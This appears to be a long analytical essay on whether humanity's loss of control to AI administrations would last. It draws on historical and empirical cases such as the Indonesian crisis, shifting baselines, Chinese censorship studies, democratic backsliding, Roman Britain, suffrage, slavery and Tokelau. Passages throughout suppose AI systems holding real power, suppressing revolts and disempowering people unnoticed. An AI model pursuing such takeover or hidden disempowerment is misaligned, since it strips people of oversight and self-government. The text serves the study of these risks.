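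A long breakdown of the AI systems would test how much of people's preference for them was habit. A London Tube strike in February 2014 was a small test of this kind, because it forced many commuters to find another route. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, found that about one in twenty of them kept the new route afterwards. So some people had been choosing a worse route out of habit, but most went back to their old one.

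### When the benefits stop

Consent that rests on comfort depends on the comfort continuing. When an administration stops delivering, people may turn against it faster than a frightened population turns against a dictator. If the shops are empty, people can see that their neighbours have the same grievance, and those who have never had to fear the police can complain at once. A government that relied on contentment may also have few police. Failure to deliver could therefore be the extra cause of reversal that premise 4 of the argument for the thesis rules out.

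Of the ten people under an AI administration, only the three dissidents protested when the police grew weaker. Suppose instead that everyone's income halves. The three dissidents' thresholds fall to 0, 1 and 2, and the seven who had approved now have thresholds of 3 to 9, so all ten protest.

Indonesia went through something similar. President Suharto had taken power in the 1960s amid mass killings, but he later justified his rule largely by economic development, and incomes grew quickly for three decades. The Asian financial crisis reached the country in the second half of 1997. In March 1998 the national assembly gave Suharto a seventh term without opposition. He resigned in May after student protests, a fuel price increase and deadly riots. The economy shrank by about 13% that year.

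Statistical studies support the idea that economic downturns can make political change more likely. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa to isolate economic shocks that politics could not have caused. They estimated that a temporary 1% fall in income raised the probability of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points. Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007 and found that faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run.

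An economic crisis may restore people's control, but it may also take control away or change nothing. Gasiorowski (1995), in *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change*, found that recessions in developing countries helped to bring down democracies but had no effect on transitions to democracy. Malaysia's economy shrank by about 7% in 1998, yet its government survived, while Suharto's government in Indonesia fell. In *Economic Crises and the Breakdown of Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), Thomas Pepinsky traced the difference to the groups that supported each government. Suharto's backers wanted incompatible remedies for the crisis, while the backers of Malaysia's government could agree on one.

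These studies do not separate regimes that people liked from regimes that they feared, so they cannot show that crises do more damage to the first kind. A dictator who rules by fear is also vulnerable when he cannot pay his soldiers. The studies do suggest that an accepted government can lose much of its advantage in a bad year. It might regain that advantage just as quickly if, as Huxley expected, people lost interest in freedom once the food returned. In that case, people would have to act before the crisis ended.

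### If the benefits never stopped

Defenders of the thesis can reply that an AI administration might hardly ever fail. Suppose a serious failure happens in 4% of years and half of these failures lead people to take back control. The yearly chance of reversal is then 2%, and the loss of control has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. If serious failures were ten times rarer, the yearly chance of reversal would fall to 0.2% and the chance of lasting fifty years would rise to about 90%. These figures are illustrative and hold only if failures are independent. Systems that ran everything on the same software might fail less often but fail everywhere at once.

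Steady delivery may also not be enough, because people judge what they receive against what they expect. Tocqueville observed in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) that the French Revolution found its strongest support in the regions where life had improved most. The sociologist James Davies argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a short, sharp reversal. If they were right, an administration that had doubled everyone's income might face anger when growth merely slowed.

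A more serious problem is that an administration that could always deliver might have no reason to. In Przeworski's bargain, owners share their profits because they need the workers, who can strike. If AI systems did the work, people would have nothing to withhold, and what they received would be more like a gift than something they had bargained for.

Rulers who do not need people's work or taxes may still spend money on them because they fear a revolt. As uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's government, which got most of its revenue from oil, announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. That fear would also disappear if AI systems could put down any revolt, as Kulveit and colleagues think they might.

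AI systems might keep providing for people because their designers gave them that aim, even if the systems gained nothing by it. People could then stay comfortable for as long as the systems kept that aim. If provision depended on incentives, it could stop once people no longer posed a threat. The loss of control might still be permanent, but it would last because people were helpless to reverse it, and comfort would explain only why they had not acted earlier.

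## Why people may not notice that control has gone

Comfort can keep people from acting on a loss of control they know about, but other people may not know they have lost anything. How long such a loss lasts depends partly on why they don't notice it. The change may be too slow to notice. Elections, parliaments and ceremonies may continue after the power behind them has moved elsewhere. Or people may be able to find out but have little desire to. These causes can operate together, but each calls for a different remedy. For example, a clearer graph might reveal a slow change, but it wouldn't help people who don't want to find out.

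### Change too slow to register

People adjust their idea of what is normal, sometimes very quickly. Writers on slow change often illustrate this with a false story about a frog that jumps out of hot water but sits still and dies if the water heats up gradually. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that intact frogs tried to escape slowly warming water, while frogs whose brains he had removed stayed in it.

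The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described one form of this adjustment in 1995 and called it the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural level and measured later declines from there. Since every generation started from a lower level than the one before, the profession forgot how many fish there had once been. In his talk *The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries*, Pauly (2016) illustrated the syndrome with photographs of anglers with their catches at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The ecologist Loren McClenachan studied the photographs and estimated that the average fish shrank from about 20 kilograms to 2.3 kilograms over that half-century. Pauly's caption described the anglers of the 1980s as "still happy and proud".

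Old records can correct a shifted baseline only if they are accurate. The world's total fish catch had been falling since the late 1980s, according to Pauly, but China over-reported its catch, which hid the decline for years.

Pauly's mechanism depends on one generation replacing another, so a society would need decades to forget a power it had lost. Individuals can shift their baselines much faster. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate*, collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts made in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many posts mentioned the weather in each county each week, and compared the week's temperature with the local average for that time of year in 1981–1990. People posted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than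 usual or a hot, humid week was hotter than usual. But this effect faded when the same unusual weather returned year after year, and after about five years people no longer remarked on it.

Moore and colleagues used these results to work out what people treat as normal. If T(y) is the temperature in year y, the baseline is

B(y) = w₂T(y − 2) + w₃T(y − 3) + … + w₈T(y − 8),

where the weights w₂ to w₈ add up to 1. People compare this year's weather with that of two to eight years ago, and the weather of two to four years ago counts most.

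If people judged political control in the same way, they would never see more than a small loss. Suppose people make all of a country's public decisions at first, and their share then falls by one percentage point a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the seven years in the baseline count equally, so that people look back five years on average.

| Years since the decline began | Share of decisions people make | Share they are used to | Loss they see | Loss since the start |
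|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 10 points |
| 40 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 40 points |
| 80 | 20% | 25% | 5 points | 80 points |

More generally, if people lose g points a year and look back L years on average, they see a loss of g × L, however long the decline has lasted. A sudden loss of 30 points would look like a loss of at least 30 points, because their baseline would not have had time to shift.

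Moore and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. Temperatures in the United States would rise far above 1981–2010 levels, yet in about 26% of years the weather would seem cooler than people expected.

The researchers also scored the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that extreme temperatures still lowered it after five to ten years, even though people had by then stopped remarking on them. People who had lost control without noticing might likewise keep suffering from the loss without knowing the cause. If so, they would be more willing to oppose it once it was disclosed than people who had felt no harm.

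Twitter posts show what people think is worth saying, which may differ from what they know. Someone who no longer tweets about hot Augusts may still tell a pollster that the climate is changing. People also feel the weather directly, but they can't feel what share of public decisions humans still make, so a loss of control might go unremarked from the start. But Moore and colleagues thought that people might not get used to storms, floods and wildfires as they do to average temperatures, so a slow loss of control that caused occasional disasters would be harder to overlook.

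### Lakes that stop freezing

A slow change is easier to see when something that used to happen stops. Princeton, New Jersey, has escaped the worst floods and fires, but its lake failed to freeze for several winters in a row, and residents missed skating on it. *Informing the Boiling Frog* recounts that Grace Liu, a student, noticed this in 2020 while looking for local effects of climate change. She and her colleagues then tested whether yes-or-no facts, such as whether a lake froze, make gradual change easier to see. They published the experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

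In the first experiment in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 766 Americans a graph of about eighty winters in a fictional town. Some saw each winter's average temperature, while the others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. The researchers made the graphs in pairs, so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. People who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at an average of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had not seen any temperatures. With records from five real lakes and another 235 people, the average ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

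The difference seems to come partly from an illusion. In another experiment, 73% of those who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although both had changed gradually. Liu and colleagues showed that an ideal statistician would tend to make the same mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a shift took place in year i is

P(shift in year i | data) ∝ P(data | shift in year i) × P(shift in year i).

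If the lake froze in most early winters and hardly any later ones, a sudden change in the odds of freezing explains the record well. But a slightly warmer winter is easy to explain as ordinary variation.

The loss of skating may also have upset people more than a line on a graph did. To check this, the researchers gave some participants the same yes-or-no data with a duller label, namely whether the winter was above or below 29°F. The duller label made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

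A political equivalent would be a yearly record of whether certain events happened, such as parliament rejecting an important bill or a minister overruling an AI system's advice. Citizens who had missed a slow decline in parliament's influence might be startled to learn that it last rejected a bill fourteen years ago. But somebody would have to keep the record and get people to look at it. The participants in the experiments saw eighty years at once, whereas people living through a change see it one year at a time. Liu and colleagues also measured only how serious people thought the change was, not whether seeing it more clearly would lead anyone to act.

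### A monarchy that no longer rules

A record of only whether an event took place can mislead if the event continues after it has lost its meaning. The British monarch still appoints the prime minister, opens Parliament and gives assent to every new law, so such a record would show no change in the monarch's power for more than three hundred years.

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided the country's institutions into dignified parts, which win people's reverence, and efficient parts, which do the governing. The monarchy was the most important dignified part, and the cabinet was the centre of the efficient parts. Bagehot thought each needed the other, because the monarchy attracted loyalty and the cabinet used it.

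Power passed from the British monarch to the cabinet over many decades, although no law abolished the monarch's right to appoint ministers or refuse bills. No monarch has refused a bill since Queen Anne in 1708. William IV replaced his government in 1834, but his new prime minister failed to win a majority at the election that followed, and the old ministers were back within months. In the 1860s Bagehot wrote that Britain had become a republic disguised as a monarchy, and that Queen Victoria would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses of Parliament sent it to her.

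Bagehot believed most people had not noticed that the queen no longer governed Britain. He compared the government to a procession in which the crowd cheers the splendid figures at the front while the real rulers ride past unnoticed in second-rate carriages. He thought this misunderstanding was useful, because uneducated people would obey a queen more readily than a committee of politicians.

He had no surveys to support this, and he was condescending about the people he described. The change also moved power from a hereditary ruler to ministers who depended on an elected House of Commons, and over time more people could vote, so the public did not lose power. The monarchs did, and they noticed. The case still shows that the outward forms of power can survive for generations after the power itself has gone, even if nobody planned the change or lied about it.

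When old institutions survive, a loss of control may also be easier to reverse, because someone can use a legal power that has long gone unused. In Australia, the governor-general represents the monarch and almost always follows ministers' advice. In 1975 the governor-general, John Kerr, used his formal powers to dismiss the elected prime minister, Gough Whitlam. If parliaments and elections survived in a country where AI systems made the real decisions, a determined majority might be able to take back control without a revolution. But Kerr had a replacement available, the leader of the opposition, whom he appointed prime minister the same day. A parliament with nobody who could replace the AI systems, like the one whose monetary experts had all retired, would find its legal powers much harder to use.

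### Little wish to find out

Anyone who suspects that an institution has lost its real power can usually investigate, but the economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a voter may have good reason not to inform herself about politics. Suppose her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and a better government would be worth £10,000 to her. Learning enough to vote well is then worth a tenth of a penny. She may follow politics because she enjoys it or considers it her duty, but she is unlikely to do so because she expects to change the result.

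Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how much people want to know when information costs them nothing. The Chinese government blocks many foreign news websites, but people can reach them with software such as a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. The researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing in 2015, set aside 331 who already used such software, and divided the rest at random:

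| What students received | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 185 |
| Encouragement to read foreign news, but no software | 328 |
| Free software for 18 months | 313 |
| Free software for 18 months and encouragement | 650 |

The encouragement lasted four months and began with newsletters about foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from China's. Four quizzes followed, each paying $2.50 for a correct answer that students could find within minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

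Free access by itself changed little. Only 55% of the students who received the software without encouragement switched it on, whereas 86% of students who won a free account with a video streaming service activated it within a week. Even among active users of the software, fewer than one in twenty regularly read foreign news. Nearly all the students knew that China censored the internet, so they knew there was something to find. Fear does not seem to have held them back either, since most of those using the software visited pornographic sites at least once, even though they knew its server logged their activity.

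The quizzes changed what students read, while the newsletters had no visible effect, and the students kept reading after the payments stopped. Encouraged students spent 3.4 minutes a week longer on the *New York Times* site than students who had received only the software. By comparison, the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States spent about 13 minutes a week there. When the free access ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang concluded that students had ignored foreign news mainly because they underestimated its value, which they discovered only by reading it.

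What the students learned spread little to other students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulations, sensitive news did not spread through the student population when many more students got free access without encouragement, but it did when all students got both access and encouragement. The participants came mostly from an elite university, and about a quarter of the original sample dropped out before the final survey, so other Chinese citizens might respond differently.

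### The day Instagram disappeared

Sudden censorship can prompt people to evade it. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked the photo-sharing site Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts studied how users responded, using 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October tagged with locations in mainland China. The number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The remaining 53% could post only by getting round the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts roughly estimated that between 8 and 16 million people evaded censorship to keep using Instagram.

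The same software also gave them access to everything else the government had blocked. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter from the mainland that day. At first, these new users mostly followed entertainers, artists and athletes, and few of them mentioned politics in Hong Kong. By the second day, they were mentioning it about as often as established users did. Blocked pages on Chinese-language Wikipedia, including pages about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, received about 160,000 more views than in the week before. People who had wanted only their photographs back came across political information they had never looked for.

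By contrast, the government had slowed Google's services for years before blocking them completely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned people off Google without giving them an urgent reason to install a VPN. They expect censorship to backfire when it is sudden, when people have no good substitute for what they have lost, and when evading it carries little risk of punishment.

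A gradual transfer of control to capable AI systems would meet neither of the first two conditions, because no service would disappear suddenly and people would have a substitute for the old way of making decisions, perhaps a better one. Even after a sudden loss, though, the effect may not last. Within months of the Instagram block, Chinese users reported that VPNs had become harder to use.

### Democracies that slide and recover

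If people seldom reversed a gradual loss of control, democracies that decayed step by step would rarely recover. Political scientists call this decay backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the courts, the press or the fairness of elections, often legally.

People may tolerate democratic backsliding even if they notice and dislike each step. Grillo and Prato (2021), in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, model voters who judge a leader partly against what they expected of him. When he attacks a democratic norm, he harms voters but also lowers their expectations of what he will do next. Grillo and Prato argue that if he then stops short of the worst, he may even become more popular, because voters who care about democracy are relieved that he did better than they expected.

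A simplified version with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let q be the quality of democracy on a scale of 0 to 10, r the quality voters expected, and s the weight they give to surprises. Their satisfaction is

q + s(q − r).

A leader who keeps democracy at 10, as everyone expected, scores 10. Another leader threatens to abolish the highest court, so voters expect democracy to fall to 5, but he only fills the court with his allies, which leaves democracy at 7. He scores 7 + 2s, where s is the weight voters give to surprises and the quality of democracy itself has a weight of 1. He therefore outscores the first leader only if s is greater than 1.5, which means voters must give surprises more weight than quality.

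These voters see everything that happens, so they notice their loss of control. Their standard shifts with events, as the Twitter users' does, but they keep caring about democracy throughout. There is little evidence yet on whether the order of a leader's attacks affects real voters in this way.

The historical record suggests that democratic backsliding is often reversed. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) examines periods since 1900 in which countries became less democratic. In 52% of them, a move back towards democracy soon followed, which the paper calls a U-turn. Over the last thirty years the share was 73%. About 90% of U-turns restored democracy to its earlier level or a higher one.

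In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the courts and public television under its influence, then lost its majority in the October 2023 election, when turnout was about 74%. The new government found the changes to the courts hard to undo, partly because the president was allied with Law and Justice and could veto legislation.

Recovery from democratic backsliding is often incomplete. Riedl and McCoy (2025) introduce fifteen case studies of backsliding and describe partial reversals in some. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, reject the optimistic view that democracies are resilient. A U-turn is also weak evidence of lasting recovery if the next government can restart the backsliding.

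Even so, the figures count heavily against the idea that gradual losses generally escape reversal. They do not show whether gradual losses last longer than sudden ones, because the data include both coups and slow decay. They are also less informative about losses that nobody notices, because a decline enters the data only if experts detect it. Suppose they record 100 declines, of which 52 are reversed, and miss another 50, none of which is reversed. The true rate of reversal would be 52 in 150, or about 35%.

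Democratic backsliding is unusually hard to hide. Opposition parties, judges and journalists lose power or work when a leader attacks them, so they have strong reasons to publicise each step. If every party and newspaper came to rely on the same AI systems, none of them would be losing power or work to a rival, so they would not have the same reason to complain.

### When people find out

Many of the Beijing students who read foreign news changed their minds about their government. Those who received both software and encouragement rated their trust in the central government about 1.6 points lower, on a scale of 0 to 10, than students without this exposure. They were also more likely to think that China's political system needed fundamental change. But Chen and Yang found them no more likely to report taking part in protests. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad did rise,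 by 13.5 percentage points from about 21%. Each student had learned the news privately and could not tell how many others knew it or cared.

In the earlier example of ten people under an AI administration, disclosure led to a mass protest because everyone learned of the loss at once and wanted control back. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this all at once too, but was divided over it. In Pew Research Center polls, 50% approved of the government's data collection and 44% disapproved in July 2013, but by the following January 40% approved and 53% disapproved.

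Most Americans did not protest, but civil liberties groups with decades of experience took the government to court. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, though it left much of the agency's other surveillance in place. This reform needed only a lukewarm majority because organised groups were ready to act and courts and legislators had the power to respond.

Disclosing a loss of control is most likely to produce opposition when people dislike what they learn, know that others have learned it too, and have some practical way of changing it. Opposition is also more likely if the news arrives suddenly. If the facts leak out over ten years, people may get used to each one before the next appears, and no single fact will seem worth a protest. People are unlikely to object if the arrangement serves them well, or if they had half suspected it and never cared enough to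 check.

The students in Beijing could also plan to leave. If every country had lost control in the same way, people would have nowhere to go, and some who would have emigrated might organise at home instead. Others would notice their disempowerment but resign themselves to it, believing that nothing could be done, and so it would continue.

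## Subordination that people accepted or grew used to

Many groups have lived under someone else's authority for generations without much open protest, and it is hard to tell from outside whether such people are resigned or contented. Four cases are useful for testing the durability thesis because some members of each group seemed to accept their position or even defended it: the peoples of the Roman provinces, women before they could vote, slaves and serfs, and the islanders of Tokelau in the Pacific. The table covers the same questions for each case, with slaves and serfs on separate rows.

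| Group | How it began | Signs of acceptance | How long it lasted | Early opponents | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britons under Rome | Invasion in AD 43 | Leading families took up Latin, togas and baths | About 370 years | Tribes that fought the invasion and later revolted | Roman government in Britain collapsed |
| Women without the full vote | Custom older than any record | Some women campaigned against suffrage | Until 1920 in Massachusetts and 1971 in Swiss national elections | Women who wrote, petitioned and founded societies | Men changed the law |
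| Slaves in the American South | Capture, sale and birth | Outward loyalty to masters | About 250 years | People who fled or rebelled | Civil war |
| Serfs in Russia | Laws that tied peasants to the land, completed in 1649 | Professed devotion to the tsar | 212 years after 1649 | People who fled or rebelled | The tsar's decree of 1861, after a lost war |
| Tokelauans | A British protectorate in 1889 | Two referendums that left their status unchanged | It continues | Islanders who voted for self-government | Nothing so far |

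None of these groups clearly ended its subordination alone. An army, a legislature or a tsar usually had to act too, so how long each arrangement lasted depended partly on what other people wanted.

### Britons in togas

The Roman historian Tacitus wrote the best-known description of people welcoming their own subjection. It appears in *Agricola*, his biography of his father-in-law, who governed Britain a generation after the invasion. Agricola encouraged the Britons to build temples and houses, praising those who were quick to do so and scolding the lazy, so that rivalry for honour replaced compulsion. He also had the sons of chiefs educated, and people who had recently scorned Latin now wanted to speak it eloquently. The toga became fashionable, and the Britons then took up baths and elegant banquets. In the translation at IntraText, an online library, all this "they called civilisation,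 when it was but a part of their servitude".

If Tacitus was right, these Britons knew that Rome ruled them but did not see that their new pleasures helped Rome rule them. Their acceptance was part endorsement and part failure to notice. But he was describing leading families, and his explanation does not cover poorer people, such as shepherds in the Welsh hills, who had no banquets. Tacitus was also a senator who disapproved of luxury in Rome, so his remark may reflect his view of Roman society as much as conditions in Britain.

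Elsewhere in the book he wrote that the Britons cheerfully put up with taxes and conscription as long as nobody oppressed them, because they were "reduced to subjection, not as yet to slavery". The revolt of AD 60 or 61 followed such oppression. Prasutagus, a king allied to Rome, had left part of his kingdom to the emperor in the hope of protecting the rest, but Roman officials plundered it, flogged his widow Boudica and raped her daughters. Her people and their neighbours burned Colchester, London and St Albans before the Roman army defeated them.

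Boudica's revolt came about 17 years after the invasion. According to *Win, Lose, or Draw* (2020), a University of Chicago thesis, the historian Stephen Dyson argued in the 1970s that revolts often came this late, in the second generation after conquest, when Rome's efforts to consolidate its power disrupted local life. This timing only partly fits La Boétie's account of custom, since the second generation remembered less freedom than the first but still rebelled. Familiarity with Roman ways didn't guarantee loyalty either. Arminius, who destroyed three legions in Germany in AD 9, was a Roman citizen and had served with the Roman army.

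After these early revolts, most provinces look quiet. Lavan's *Writing revolt in the early Roman empire* describes the usual picture of the first two centuries AD, in which the few large rebellions mostly took place in outlying areas or soon after conquest, and peasant revolt is almost invisible. Judaea, the main exception, rebelled in AD 66, almost 130 years after Roman troops first took Jerusalem, and again in 132.

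Ando, in *Imperial Ideology and Provincial Loyalty in the Roman Empire* (2000), attributes the empire's long life to a gradually developed consensus in favour of Roman rule rather than to military power. The empire had fewer officials than a large modern university, so it could hardly have supervised everybody. Ando's account is the strongest historical support for the idea that acceptance makes rule last, but it fits some provinces better than others. Britain kept a garrison of roughly a tenth of the Roman army, partly to guard the northern frontier, and those soldiers could also deal with unrest.

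Provincials also had more reason to accept Roman rule over time. Trajan, who became emperor in 98, came from Spain, and Septimius Severus, who took power in 193, came from what is now Libya. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire. Most of them still had no say in how it was run, but the distinction between conquerors and conquered had largely disappeared. Some of the loyalty that Ando describes may therefore have come from people who no longer thought of the Romans as a separate people.

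A falling rate of revolt would not by itself prove that anyone had grown used to Roman rule, because the peoples most inclined to revolt would tend to do so early. Suppose Rome conquers 100 peoples, of whom 50 have a 4% chance of a first revolt each year and 50 will never revolt. In the first year, the rate of first revolts is 2%. Fifty years later, only six or seven of the rebellious peoples have not yet revolted, and the yearly rate among all the peoples that have not yet revolted is about 0.5%. The rate has fallen by about three-quarters although nobody's attitude has changed.

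### Women who campaigned against their own vote

John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that women's subordination began with men's greater physical strength, which the law later turned into a right. But men wanted affection as well as obedience from the women they lived with, "not a forced slave but a willing one". Mill wrote that other masters relied on fear, whereas men used the whole force of education, teaching girls from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others.

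Mill denied that women had consented to their subordination. Many had protested in print, and thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote. He thought many more would have complained if it had been safe. A wife who proved in court that her husband had beaten her usually had to return to his power, which hardly any other victim of a crime had to do. Mill thus attributed women's silence both to force and to the shaping of their wants, but he had no way to measure how much each contributed.

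In Massachusetts, some women organised against expanding women's right to vote. Women had been able to vote for local school committees since 1879. In 1895 the legislature called a non-binding referendum on letting them vote in all municipal elections. Everyone qualified to vote for school committees could take part, according to the Acton Historical Society. According to the National Park Service's *Anti-suffrage in Massachusetts*, both sides thought the referendum was a political stunt but campaigned fiercely.

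Women founded the Massachusetts Association Opposed to the Further Extension of Suffrage to Women. They held conventions, wore red roses and claimed that "the great majority" of women did not want to vote, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Massachusetts Debates a Woman's Right to Vote*. Many leading members came from rich, well-connected families. They could already influence public life through charities and relatives, so they had less to gain from the vote than women who worked in mills.

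The proposal lost by 187,837 votes to 109,174, according to Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures*. Only about 23,000 women voted, but they favoured suffrage by 25 to one, according to When and Where in Boston's *Women's suffrage is overwhelmingly approved by Massachusetts voters*. Men opposed the change by about two to one.

Around 600,000 women could have registered, but only about 4% of them voted, so the women's result, though strongly in favor of suffrage, doesn't show how many women wanted it. The share could be anywhere from under 4%, if every woman who stayed at home was against suffrage, to over 99%, if every one of them was for it. Some of those who stayed at home may have been indifferent, while others may have had husbands who objected or seen no point in a nonbinding vote. Suffragists also said that their opponents had advised women to stay at home so that abstention would count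 as opposition.

Anti-suffragists did use the referendum this way. The Lewis Suffrage Collection's *No woman suffrage vote*, a leaflet from the following years, cited it to argue that women would not get the vote until most of them wanted it. Such a rule helps keep any accepted subordination in place, because it treats silence as refusal and requires people without power to organise a majority before anyone will consider giving them some.

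No one in Massachusetts ever had to show that this majority existed. In 1915 the state's men rejected a suffrage amendment by 65% to 35%, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts 1915 ballot measures*. According to Mass Moments, after the United States entered the First World War, suffragists offered to support the war in exchange for the vote, President Woodrow Wilson called suffrage a necessary war measure, and the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote throughout the country in 1920. The women's association against suffrage dissolved soon afterwards, and its members, who had defended their exclusion for 25 years, did not keep fighting for it.

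Switzerland denied women the national vote for much longer. In national referendums, 67% of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959 and 66% accepted it in 1971. A national league of Swiss women campaigned against suffrage. But only men could vote in either referendum, so the results do not show how many women accepted their position. When the canton of Geneva consulted its women in 1952, about 85% of those who took part wanted the vote, but Geneva's men still rejected it.

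Swiss women's protests became louder in the late 1960s, after the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage. Thousands of people marched on Bern in March 1969. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until the federal court overruled them in 1990. Much of the Swiss delay was due to the people who already had power, so not all of it is evidence of how long accepted subordination lasts.

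### What happened when the army came

The historian Eugene Genovese found a kind of acceptance even in slavery. In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), he described the paternalism of slaveholders in the American South, who claimed to look after their slaves as a father looks after his family, in return for labour and loyalty. Genovese argued that slaves accepted the idea of mutual duties but gave it their own meaning. They came to regard a garden plot or a free Sunday as a right, though the planter might think of it as a gift, and they resisted when he took it away.

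Genovese thought this bargain protected slaves' self-respect, because a master who had duties to them was recognising them as people. It also tied each slave to a particular master, which made it harder for slaves to act together. On his account, accommodation and resistance were parts of the same behaviour. Critics replied that he had taken the planters' picture of themselves too seriously. These planters whipped slaves and sold hundreds of thousands of people away from their families.

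Slaves often ran away. John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimated in *Runaway Slaves* (1999) that more than 50,000 did so each year, mostly for days or weeks. Open revolt was rarer and ended badly. After Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831, the authorities hanged Turner, and militias and mobs killed many black people who had taken no part. The political scientist James C. Scott pointed out that uprisings in the American South were invariably fatal, so slaves preferred to flee, pilfer, work slowly and pretend to comply. The rarity of revolt is therefore weak evidence that they accepted slavery. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where a revolt had a better chance of succeeding, slaves rose in 1791 and eventually founded the state of Haiti.

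The American Civil War tested the loyalty that masters thought they saw. As the Union army advanced, around half a million of the South's four million slaves reached its lines. Genovese described many slaveholders' shock when the house servants they trusted most left, sometimes before anyone else. In 1861 Mary Chesnut, a planter's wife, noticed that her servants showed no reaction to the outbreak of war, and wondered in her diary whether they were stupid or "wiser than we are; silent and strong, biding their time". Most slaves did not flee during the war, but many lived far from Union troops or could not travel with small children.

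Russian serfs professed devotion to the tsar and blamed landlords and officials for their misery, but they still rebelled. In 1773 the Cossack Emelian Pugachev claimed to be Tsar Peter III, who had died 11 years earlier, and led a huge revolt. When the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, peasants at the village of Bezdna decided that the true decree gave them all the land and that officials were hiding it. Soldiers shot dozens of them. The historian Daniel Field argued in *Rebels in the Name of the Tsar* (1976) that peasants professed this faith in forms that suited their interests. For example, claiming to obey the tsar's secret orders gave a peasant an excuse not to pay his landlord.

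Slavery in the American South and serfdom in Russia each lasted more than two centuries, and force was used throughout both. Long survival alone is therefore poor evidence that people accepted a system. These cases do not refute the durability thesis, which is only that loss of control lasts longer when people accept it or fail to notice it than when it is imposed by force.

### The islands that could leave

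Tokelau differs from the other cases because its people could change their status by voting. New Zealand has administered the three atolls, which have about 1,500 inhabitants, since 1926. In 2006 and 2007 Tokelauans voted on self-government in free association with New Zealand, an arrangement the Cook Islands and Niue already had. Tokelau's own representative body, the General Fono, required a two-thirds majority. The figures come from Scoop's *Tokelau Votes To Retain Status Quo* and UN News' *Tokelau narrowly rejects self-government option in UN-supervised ballot*.

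| | February 2006 | October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes | 581 | 692 |
| For self-government | 349 (60.1%) | 446 (64.4%) |
| Against | 232 (39.9%) | 246 (35.6%) |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 388 | 462 |
| Short by | 39 | 16 |

A clear majority of Tokelau's voters chose self-government in both referendums, and a simple majority rule would have changed its status in 2006, although people sometimes cite it as a colony that chose to remain one. Support also grew between the two referendums, as valid votes rose by 111, with 97 more for self-government and only 14 more against. The result that Hooper (2006) called unexpected came from the two-thirds rule as much as from public opinion.

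Helen Clark, New Zealand's prime minister, concluded that Tokelauans did not want such a change at that time, according to Scoop's *Tokelau referendum votes for status quo* (2007). But the Government of Tokelau's official guide for voters, *2007 Referendum*, had warned that a rejection would mean only that voters had turned down this particular package, not that they supported the present situation.

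The choice may also have seemed small. Neil Walter, New Zealand's administrator of Tokelau, said the islands had already run themselves for many years and the change would have confirmed the status quo. He thought people had been understandably cautious about a complex question, according to PacLII's *Tokelau votes to stay with NZ*. Tokelauans already made most of their own decisions and could vote again, so their position was closer to delegation than to disempowerment. Matauala's *Independence* reports that in 2022 they decided to settle their future status by 2025/26, with full independence among the options.

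PINA's *New Zealand closes down Tokelau self-governance* (June 2026) reported that New Zealand wanted to take over the management of Tokelau's fishing waters. Tokelau had also lost its place in a regional fishing scheme that had been earning it about US$8 million a year. The reporter thought New Zealand was quietly resuming colonial rule. New Zealand's foreign ministry said it understood that Tokelau was trying to regain its place, and that the ministry was ready to help. If the reporter is right, the voters of 2006 and 2007 left New Zealand with a power that seemed harmless while nobody used it. Pettit would say that the islanders were exposed to domination all along.

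### Consent as a performance

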